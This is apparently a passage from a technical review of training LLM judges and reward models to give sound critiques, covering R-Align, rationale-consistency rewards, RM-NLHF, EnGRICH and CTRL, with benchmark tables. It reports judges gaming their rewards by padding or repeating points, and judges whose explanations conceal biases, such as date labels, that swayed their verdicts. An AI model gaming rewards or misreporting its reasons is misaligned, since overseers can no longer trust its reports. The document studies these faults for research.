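Two equally accurate judges can have very different effects on the policy they train. Suppose exactly one answer in each benchmark pair has a bulleted list, and it is the better answer in 75% of pairs. A judge that always picks the list is right 75% of the time, and so is a judge that assesses the content but errs at random on a quarter of the pairs. In training, the policy's answer earns +1 if the judge prefers it to a reference answer without a list, and −1 if the judge prefers the reference. The first judge gives +1 to any answer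 with a list, so once the policy always writes lists, its reward no longer depends on quality. The second judge gives answers better than the reference an average reward of 0.5 and worse answers −0.5, whatever their format.

RRM-32B may have had shortcuts of this kind, but the experiment can't establish that they caused the collapse, because the two judges also differ in size and training. Qwen3-14B also comes from the same family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that PPO can go badly when the reward model and the policy have different starting models.

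### Rewarding only sound critiques

A fairer comparison starts both judges from the same model and changes only what they are rewarded for. Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Verdict-only training gives a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. R-Align, the method named in the study's title, adds a condition:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and the critique is sound}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

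Having Gemini check every critique during training would have cost too much, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acted as the meta-judge. Its decisions matched Gemini's reasonably well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 84% to 91%. Lai and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. Before RLHF, the policy had averaged 53.9 over eight tests. The judges' figures in the table are from HelpSteer3.

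| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

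Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but made its critiques worse. Spurious correctness also rose on the other two benchmarks, by about 9 points on each. At 8 billion parameters, spurious correctness changed by no more than about 2 points on any benchmark, so verdict-only training doesn't always damage critiques. R-Align lowered spurious correctness at both sizes.

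The policies trained with R-Align judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained with verdict-only judges. About half of this lead at 14 billion parameters, and two thirds at 8 billion, came from WildBench and Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks consist of general requests, and language models grade the answers. These graders may share some of the preferences that the R-Align judges learned from Gemini.

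Five of the eight tests cover mathematics, science questions, code and checkable instructions. A program can score these, so shared taste can't explain why the R-Align policies led the verdict-only ones by averages of 1.7 and 1.2 points. But the R-Align policies still scored below the starting policy, which averaged 57.8 on the five tests before RLHF. RLHF with each of the six judges lowered that average, to between 53.7 and 57.2, and the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge lowered it least. Lai and colleagues give no error bars, and two of the five tests are the small AIME contests, so a difference of one or two points could be partly luck.

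### What the correlation rests on

The study's strongest claim is that fidelity predicts how good the tuned policy will be. Across the three benchmarks, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average score, while label accuracy correlated only weakly with it.

These correlations depend heavily on RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues do not list its policy's average, but five of the six published correlations come out exactly right if there were seven judges and RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8. That is less than a point above the policy's score before RLHF and well below the other six. Without it, the published scores give a different picture:

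| Correlation with the policy's average | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but accuracy now appears to have some predictive value, since most of its apparent failure came from a single judge. Six judges is also a very small sample, and the relation doesn't hold in every comparison. For example, verdict-only training lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's fidelity by 4.4 points on HelpSteer3, yet the policy tuned with it did slightly better than the policy tuned with the untrained judge.

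### Reasons written to fit a label

Gemini both wrote the reference critiques and applied them in the benchmark, so they need scrutiny too. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human reviewers into one critique. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so Gemini received the human label with instructions to write a critique defending it, citing tone, brevity or formatting if the answers didn't differ in any important way.

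A reference written like this can be a rationalisation. When Gemini judged the PPE pairs without seeing the labels, its verdicts matched only 62.7% of the labels. For the rest, it had to justify a choice it would not have made. A judge that reached the labelled verdict for a better reason could fail the check.

Gemini also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two benchmarks. Its critiques would be expected to resemble references it wrote itself, but judges from other developers also did well. GPT-5 with reasoning had rates of 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9% on the three benchmarks, so the check must measure more than resemblance to Gemini. Lai and colleagues take such agreement between judges and references as a sign that the reasons behind good preference data are mostly objective, but they accept that strict matching could penalise a valid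 alternative reason.

People also repeated the meta-judge's task on 53 HelpSteer3 critiques and agreed closely with Gemini, with an F1 score of 0.90. That supports Gemini's use of the references but doesn't test whether the references are correct.

The policies' test scores don't depend on the references, so none of this undermines the scores, but it does affect how to explain them. The verdict-only judge learned from one label per pair, whereas the R-Align judge also learned from a much stronger model's explanation of that label. The extra training could have improved the R-Align judge in ways that have little to do with how sound its critiques are.

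### Matching human reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, relied on human reasons throughout. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, covering code, science, general conversation and several languages. GPT-5 split the reviewers' comments into single, specific points and removed vague or repeated ones, which left an average of 4.4 points per pair. (*EnGRICH* (2026) splits critiques into single claims in a similar way.)

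In one comparison, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The reviewers made four points: answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, while answer B leaves out the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini correctly preferred B. The critique by o3 covered three of the four points, but the one by o3-mini covered none. It praised B's emojis and noted that B labels its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either answer.

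*Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points that a judge recovers:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{M_k}{|H_k|}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $|H_k|$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, and $M_k$ is the total score of the best matching between those points and the judge's. Another language model scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's points can match only one human point, so a broad complaint that A ignores the instructions can't count several times. Judges may give at most five reasons each, so they can't list everything they can think of. In this example, o3 gets 3/4 and o3-mini gets 0.

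Across 19 models, consistency and accuracy generally rose together, but o3-mini was nearly as accurate as o3 with almost half its consistency. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well one reviewer's points would match another's. The measure also ignores false claims, so a judge that recovers all four human points and invents a fifth still scores 1. However, the scores barely depended on which language model did the matching, and the models ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators.

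Wang and colleagues also made consistency part of the judge's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_k P_k\,m_k$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives three reasons. If the first and third match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29, because the judge put an unmatched reason first. Unlike R-Align's reward, this one gives partial credit and is higher when the judge lists important reasons early.

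They trained one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge this way and another on verdicts alone, then tuned a policy with each and tested both policies on the two parts of Arena Hard v2.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Judge's consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Policy's score, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
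| Policy's score, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The confidence intervals for the 7-point gain in creative writing don't overlap, running from 60.3 to 63.6 for verdict-only training and from 67.5 to 71.0 for training on reasons as well. The intervals for hard prompts do overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts benefit most because they often contain constraints, such as word limits, that a careless judge doesn't check.

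During training, the two judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but the quality of their reasons diverged. With verdict-only training, vague claims that could not be checked against the text became more common, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding the reward for reasons brought that share down to 0.05%. Verdict-only training did nothing to preserve checks such as counting words, which take effort and earn no more reward than praising an answer's detail.

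Wang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive alignment", a term that in AI safety usually describes a model that has goals of its own and behaves well in training so that developers won't change them. Their experiments don't show this. One would expect a judge rewarded only for its verdicts to give good verdicts and poor critiques, and there is no evidence that it hides a better understanding or intends to mislead anyone.

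This is better evidence than the comparison with RRM-32B, because both judges share a starting model and the reasons came from people. But the judge trained on reasons also gave more accurate verdicts, scoring 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning comparisons. The policy may have improved because more of its rewards were correct. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were equally accurate but are different models, so neither study isolates the effect of sounder critiques when accuracy is equal.

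### Whether the critique produces the verdict

A critique may play no part in the verdict it accompanies. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that writing a critique first forces the model to identify what matters in a comparison. But the model could also favour one answer as soon as it has read both, then write a critique to fit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that sees only the text can't distinguish these cases. A meta-judge has the same limitation, because it can check whether a critique is sound but not whether the judge used it.

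One way to look for unstated reasons is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, for example marking one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label, and its explanations never mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. A Qwen3 model mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations of factual comparisons, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), a similar study, found no explanation that acknowledged a label.

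These results apply less directly to generative reward models than they seem to. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judges for the chosen answer before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier. The experiment does show that a plausible explanation can leave out something that changed the verdict.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared different orders for the steps in a judgement. Judges ranked two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The labels saying which was which were hidden, correct, swapped or replaced by an uninformative badge. Labels substantially affected both the judgements and the explanations. To reduce this effect, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The notes were then locked, and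 the judge scored the summaries from them alone, which made its judgements markedly less sensitive to the labels. This procedure ties the scores to the notes, whereas a judge that is only asked to reason before choosing can ignore what it wrote.

Research on models that solve problems gives further reason for doubt. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and a judge trained only on verdicts learns from the same kind of reward. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies answers that a model has settled on before writing out its reasoning. In one model trained to reason, simple classifiers had some success predicting the final answer from the model's internal activity, but altering that activity mostly failed to change the answer. The written reasoning may matter more in such a model, or the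 method of altering the activity may have been too weak. The paper also argues that a model already confident of its answer gains little from working it out again, which would also apply to a judge comparing an excellent answer with a poor one.

Removing the critique and checking whether the verdict stays the same would not be a sufficient test. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same when the model had strong beliefs, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when its beliefs were weak. An unchanged verdict may therefore mean only that the comparison was easy.

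The most direct evidence that intermediate steps can affect a verdict comes from *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its judge is a model trained to replace its written evaluation with a much shorter series of internal steps, which it generates one after another before giving its verdict. Each step is a blend of the numerical representations of several tokens. Because the model also receives a rubric, the researchers could run a controlled experiment on 398 pairs of answers.

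The researchers first changed one criterion in the judge's rubric to favour a particular answer. The log-odds of that answer winning rose by an average of 4.58, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference. They then gave the judge the original rubric but inserted the internal steps it had produced under the altered one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, enough to move an even choice to 94%. Steps produced under a reworded criterion with the same meaning had a much smaller effect. The verdict therefore depended on the content of the steps, although the difference between 4.58 and 2.75 suggests that the rubric also influenced it directly.

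This shows that a judge can use its own intermediate work, but that work is not readable text, and the model had learned in training to rely on it. The evidence for written critiques is more mixed. Ye and colleagues found that changing the critique writer could raise or lower a scalar reward model's accuracy by many points, so reward models can learn to depend on critiques in their input. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, it began to give verdicts inconsistent with those reasons, so in that judge the critique did not determine the verdict.

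In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the policy received only the verdict, so any real difference between the policies must have come from different verdicts on their answers. R-Align must therefore have changed the judge's verdicts as well as its critiques. This could be because the verdict depends on the critique, or because training the judge to write better critiques changed parameters that also affect its verdicts.

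If verdicts follow from critiques, correcting a critique will correct the reward. If both come from the same earlier impression, unsound critiques can still help developers choose between judges, but training a judge to write sounder critiques may leave its faulty verdicts unchanged. A direct test would keep the two answers fixed, replace a sound written critique with an unsound one, and record how often the verdict changes. Neither *R-Align* nor Wang and colleagues report such a test.

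## Teaching reward models from a small stock of human critiques

R-Align and the reward for rationale consistency both need a reference critique for every pair of answers the judge learns from. Most preference data has no critiques, only a label marking the preferred answer. Two studies from 2026 try to use a limited number of human critiques to improve training on a much larger set of labelled pairs.

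The label alone is a weak training signal because it has only two possible values. Suppose a judge finds the deciding flaw in 40% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. Guessing gives it the right verdict in another 30%, so three in seven of its rewards go to critiques that missed the flaw. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the same 40%. Developers who train models on mathematics often discard true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them to make the model supply the answer, but they can't do that when the task is to choose between two answers.

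Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts still favours sound critiques, since they get a reward close to 1 and guesses average 0.5. But shortcuts can also beat guessing. If the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons, a judge that always picks it and praises its detail gets an average reward of 0.65. And when every critique in a GRPO group reaches the right verdict, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the best one.

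*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published in January 2026 by a team at Alibaba, measured how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. They very rarely did so on mathematics problems. When comparing responses, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 with 44%.

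### Where the human critiques come from

Both studies take their human critiques from HelpSteer3, the public data that Lai and colleagues also used. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons at NVIDIA for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently, said how much better one answer was, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model.

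A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has longer feedback, with each piece running 50 to 250 words on a single answer. It keeps three pieces of feedback for each of 81,642 answers, about 245,000 in all, written by over 7,000 annotators. Feedback on code was the longest because annotators often had to check how the code used real software libraries and could then point to specific faults.

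Neither paper gives the cost of its human critiques, but preferences alone are expensive to collect, and writing a reason takes longer than choosing an answer. The reasons also have to be sound. When the NVIDIA team read early feedback, they found that an annotator who disagreed sharply with the others was usually mistaken, so they kept only the three judgements that agreed most.

### Scoring a critique by the points people made

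The Alibaba team's method, RM-NLHF, gives a judge extra reward when its critique makes the same *core points* as the human critique. GPT-5-mini extracts these points, each strong enough to justify the choice by itself, from both critiques. If the human critique mentions a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, that error is the only human point that counts. Two points match only if they have the same meaning and the same target, so praise for answer A's detail doesn't match praise for answer B's.

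With $H$ human points, $J$ points from the judge and $M$ matches, the similarity is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{H+J}$$

If people made two points and the judge made three, one match gives 0.4 and two matches give 0.8. The judge's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

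where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The threshold can be harsh. A judge that finds the fatal error but adds two other core points scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus.

A critique with the wrong verdict receives no reward, even if it makes many of the points in the human critique. The team found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques anyway. The rule also discourages verdicts that contradict the critique, which a judge can start to give when it is rewarded for its reasons alone.

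The team first tried rewarding *recall*, the share of human points that the judge covers. The judge learned to list far too many points, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. If a human makes two points and the judge lists ten that include both, the judge has perfect recall but an F1 score of only 0.33.

F1 could also be gamed in long runs. The judge began repeating the same criticism, which made its critiques very long and raised their reward while its verdicts got worse. The team then had GPT-5-mini check critiques for repetition first and give repetitive ones a reward of zero. This closes one loophole, but the checker is also a learned judge, and a long enough run may expose others.

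### A test on 49 critiques

Before training, the team tested several ways of checking a critique. They labelled a judge's critiques of 49 HelpSteer3 comparisons as correct or incorrect, then used three language models to try to reproduce those labels, either by judging each critique directly or by measuring its similarity to the human critique.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
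|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 73% | 49% | 27% |
| F1 with all human points | 86% | 78% | 76% |
| F1 with core human points | 92% | 86% | 73% |

GPT-5-mini judged 24 of the 49 critiques correctly when it judged them directly and 42 when it compared core points. The sample is so small that each critique changes the accuracy by two percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 36–62% and 73–93%, so the advantage of having a human critique is probably real for this model. Comparing all points gave 38 correct judgments, so the advantage of core points over all points could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini did better with all points than with core points.

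The comparison also gives the similarity method more information, because it has a person's account of what is wrong with the answers, while a direct judge has to identify the flaws itself. If the researchers relied on the human critiques when they labelled the 49 examples, that would favour the similarity scores further.

They chose GPT-5-mini with core points because it costs much less than Gemini. At 86%, it would misjudge about one critique in seven during training.

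### Predicting the score where nobody wrote a critique

For pairs that have only a label, RM-NLHF predicts the reward $R$ with a scalar model called MetaRM, which starts as a copy of the judge. MetaRM takes the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique as input, and learns from the pairs that have human critiques. DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model had a similar role but learned only from whether verdicts were right.

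On a pair without a human critique, a wrong verdict still gets a reward of 0. A right one gets the higher of 1 and MetaRM's prediction. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

As training goes on, the judge writes critiques unlike the ones MetaRM learned from. The team therefore updates MetaRM at every training step, using the judge's new critiques of the pairs that also have human critiques. MetaRM then scores the judge's critiques of the remaining pairs. To test this, the team hid the human critiques for half of the HelpSteer3 data and trained two judges.

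| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM, fixed after initial training | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM, updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |

These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks. The updated version did about as well as a judge that had human critiques for all the data. Surprisingly, the version in the verdict-only row, which used human critiques on half the pairs and bare verdicts on the other half, did worse than one that ignored the critiques altogether. The team attributes this to conflicting reward signals but didn't test that explanation directly.

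### What RM-NLHF gains

The main training run used 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 had human critiques. The published average for the 7-billion-parameter judge is 64.8%, but the seven scores in the same row average 63.4%. The same judge trained on the same data without any reward for its critiques averaged 61.6%. Rewarding critiques therefore raised the average by about 1.9 points, rather than the 3.2 points implied by the published averages. Rewarding good critiques even when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%.

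RM-R1 at the same size averaged 57.6%, but most of RM-NLHF's lead over it remains when the critique reward is removed, so that part of the lead must come from the data or other parts of the training. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored higher than all of them, at 68.7%. At 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF reached 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for RM-R1 and 71.8% for a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. There is no verdict-only version of the 32-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell how much the human critiques contributed to its score.

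The team also used each of the two small judges to tune a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps of GRPO. On Arena-Hard v2 prompts, four language models preferred the policy tuned with RM-NLHF in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4%. The lead depended heavily on the grader, at 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro but under 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result.

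RM-NLHF also did better than the verdict-only judge on code, as measured by automatically scored tests. When the judges picked the best of eight programs, RM-NLHF raised the share that passed all tests from 77.1% to 86.0%, while the verdict-only judge lowered it to 75.0%. On mathematics, the two judges differed by less than 2 points.

### A rubric for each pair

RM-NLHF reduces a human critique to a single number. Two critiques that miss different points can get the same score, so the score doesn't identify which point the judge missed. *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, tries to keep the points separate.

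Its training uses two auxiliary models. A *rubric generator* reads the prompt and both answers and writes one to five points that a good critique of this pair should make. A *verifier* labels each point as matched if the judge's critique covers it correctly, missing if the critique omits it or covers it only partly, and incorrect if the critique contradicts it. For the two versions of `n_lists`, a point might be that one answer repeats a single list. The verifier would label this point missing if the critique mentioned only the function's name, and incorrect if the critique said the lists were separate.

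With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, precision is $m/(m+e)$ and recall is $m/(m+u+e)$. The F1 score combines them:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Suppose a critique matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its score is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Adding the missing point would raise the score to 0.80, and correcting the wrong one would raise it to 0.89. Deleting the wrong claim would raise it to 0.75, so the judge scores higher by leaving out a point than by misstating it.

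A right verdict earns $1+\lambda q$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5, so this critique would earn 1.33. A wrong verdict still earns 0. Because $q$ varies even among critiques with the right verdict, the judge can now learn from groups in which every verdict was right.

Human critiques are used to train the rubric generator. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned 12,000 of them into lists of points, and the generator learned to write such lists without seeing the critiques. The generator keeps learning while the judge trains. On pairs with a human critique, its reward depends on whether its rubric ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as the human points do. On the other pairs, its rubric only has to score critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Training on these pairs therefore again relies on the weak signal from the label, and a rubric that favours a shortcut to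 the right verdict could earn a high reward.

### When every attempt fails

The judge writes eight critiques of each pair. If all eight reach the wrong verdict, the judge learns nothing from the pair under ordinary GRPO. EnGRICH picks one of the failures at random and has the judge try again, with the rubric and the verifier's labels as hints. The prompt doesn't reveal the right verdict or that the first one was wrong.

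If the judge reaches the right verdict on the retry, the new critique replaces the failed one. With a score of 0.67, it gets an advantage of 1.17, while the seven remaining failures get −0.17 each. The update treats the new critique as a response to the original prompt, without the hints, so the judge learns to produce it unaided.

With only two choices, any retry that changes its verdict must succeed. EnGRICH accepts the retry based only on its format and verdict, even if its critique scores no better. A judge that changed its verdict for no good reason would still get an advantage of at least 0.875, and up to half as much again for a good critique. The paper acknowledges that a successful retry doesn't guarantee better evidence.

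### Results with 12,000 human critiques

Of the 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques, and the other 48,000 had only labels. The researchers trained two judges with each of several methods and tested them on seven benchmarks.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
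| Rationale consistency, human-critique pairs only | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH did best on all seven benchmarks at both sizes. In this rerun, RM-NLHF was no better than verdict-only training. The rerun used different starting models, fewer pairs and a lighter form of training that changes only a small set of added parameters, so it doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that the gain from reducing critiques to a number is fragile. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's, and EnGRICH's results have had no such outside test.

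Removing one part of EnGRICH at a time shows where the gain comes from. Spurious correctness here is the share of the 12-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts whose critiques agreed too little with the human ones, as checked by GPT-5.5.

| Version | Accuracy, 4B | Accuracy, 12B | Spurious correctness, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2% | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No guided retries | 68.3% | 69.3% | 19.9% |
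| No reward for the critique | 66.9% | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No critique reward or retries on label-only pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator frozen after imitation | 66.2% | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Freezing the rubric generator removed nearly all of the accuracy gain over verdict-only training at 4 billion parameters, and at 12 billion it left accuracy below that of verdict-only training. So the generator has to keep adapting after it learns to imitate human points, and four fifths of the pairs it adapts on have no human critique. The human critiques still matter. With the labels kept fixed, both the judge's accuracy and its critiques improved with each increase in the number of human critiques used in training, from none to 3,000, 6,000 and all 12,000.

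They then used the 12-billion-parameter judges to tune a 4-billion-parameter policy, again for 100 steps of GRPO. The judges ranked eight answers to each prompt in a knockout tournament, and an answer's final place determined its reward.

| Judge used for tuning | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdict only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
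| Rationale consistency | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

IFEval is the most informative of the three benchmarks, because a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, while language models grade the other two. Only the policy tuned with EnGRICH improved on IFEval. But it gained only 12 of the 541 prompts over its starting point and 18 over verdict-only tuning, and the researchers report one run per judge. EnGRICH's judge also gives more accurate verdicts than the others, so here too the policy may have improved because of better verdicts rather than sounder critiques.

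### What survives of the human critique

When a pair has a human critique, RM-NLHF compares the judge's output with it directly, but keeps only whether the match was good enough. EnGRICH keeps separate points and can identify which ones the judge missed. But the rubric generator produces those points even when a human critique exists, so the judge trains against a model's prediction of what people would say about the pair. The human critique only helps correct the rubric generator.

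The two scores also treat extra claims differently. In RM-NLHF, a core point that no human made lowers the F1 score, whether it is invented or a real flaw that the annotators overlooked. EnGRICH's precision covers only the points in the rubric, so a critique that matches all of them can add an invented bug and still score 1.

### When annotators share a bias

Neither method distinguishes good human reasons from bad ones. Suppose annotators prefer the buggy `n_lists` because it has a helpful comment and the correct version has none. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, RM-NLHF gives a reward of 1.5 to a judge that picks the buggy version and praises the comment, 1 to a judge that picks it for some other reason, and 0 to a judge that finds the shared list and picks the correct version. Verdict-only training would also reward the annotators' choice, giving 1, 1 and 0, but the critique reward adds 0.5 for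 matching their reason.

HelpSteer3 has similar biases. Its annotators were instructed to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a scalar reward model on the code comparisons alone and tested it on RM-Bench. The model chose the correct answer 94.0% of the time when length and formatting favoured that answer, but 52.2% of the time when they favoured the wrong one.

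Answer length affected a reward model trained on English comparisons more than one trained on multilingual comparisons. The English model preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the multilingual model, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different companies supplied the annotators for the two datasets, which may explain the difference, but the prompts and languages also differed.

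These reward models learned from preferences, not from the written reasons, but the same annotators supplied both. Filtering doesn't remove a bias the annotators share. Keeping the three judgements that agree most discards the annotator who saw things differently and raises the measured agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89). The auxiliary models can then spread the bias. RM-NLHF applies what it learned from 36,255 critiques to about 128,000 other pairs, many from unrelated sources. The Alibaba team warns that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit groups with other regional or cultural preferences.

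With written reasons, a developer can at least see the bias, count how often critiques praise comments or length, and remove those points before training. This is impossible with a bare label. Neither study tried it, and neither trained a judge on deliberately slanted critiques to measure how far the slant would spread.

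## Training critique models by whether the answer improves

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH reward a critique for agreeing with critiques people wrote, or with a model's prediction of what they would write. Developers can also score a critique without using human critiques, by giving it to the model that wrote the answer, having that model revise, and checking whether the revised answer is better.

If a critique of the buggy `n_lists` points out that all the lists are the same object, the model will probably fix the bug. A test that changes one list and checks the others will then pass, and the critique earns a reward of 1. If the critique only objects to the function's name, the model renames the function, the test still fails, and the critique earns 0. The reward depends only on the test result, so nobody has to read the critiques.

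Reinforcement learning here trains the critique model, while the model that answers and revises usually stays frozen. Papers call this second model the actor or the generator, but "answering model" is clearer because it isn't the policy being trained.

### Repaired answers and spoiled ones

A critique can also do harm, because a model told that its correct answer is wrong may change it. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 answers are correct before revision. If the critique model faults every answer, revision fixes 20 of the 40 wrong answers but spoils 15 of the correct ones, leaving 65 correct. With a more selective critique model, revision fixes only 15 but spoils only 2, leaving 73 correct.

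The critique models differ in *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model that faults everything has none. It may still have more *helpfulness*, the ability to get a wrong answer repaired, since its critiques led to five more repairs. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that a model can be better at detecting flawed answers than at saying what is wrong with them. Training on revisions has the opposite problem, because it can make a model better at getting wrong answers repaired than at detecting them.

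### CTRL: code that passes its tests after revision

CTRL is the method of *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025). Both of its models start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. For each program, the critique model writes eight critiques, and the answering model revises the program once for each. With $y_i$ as the program revised after critique $i$, the reward is

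$$R(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ passes all tests}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRPO then trains the critique model on each group of eight rewards. The tests run only during training. After training, the critique model receives only the problem and the program.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the value critic's predictions were unstable. They think this is because a critique's quality depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to tell which tokens led to the reward.

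Few critiques lead to a successful repair at first, so the model learns by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. It writes critiques with a hint from the test results, such as the failing input and the expected output, then learns to write the same critiques without the hint. Training used 18,820 competition problems. The table shows results on CodeContests, a separate set of hard problems. All figures are shares of all problems.

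| Source of the critique | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | – | – | 7.88% |
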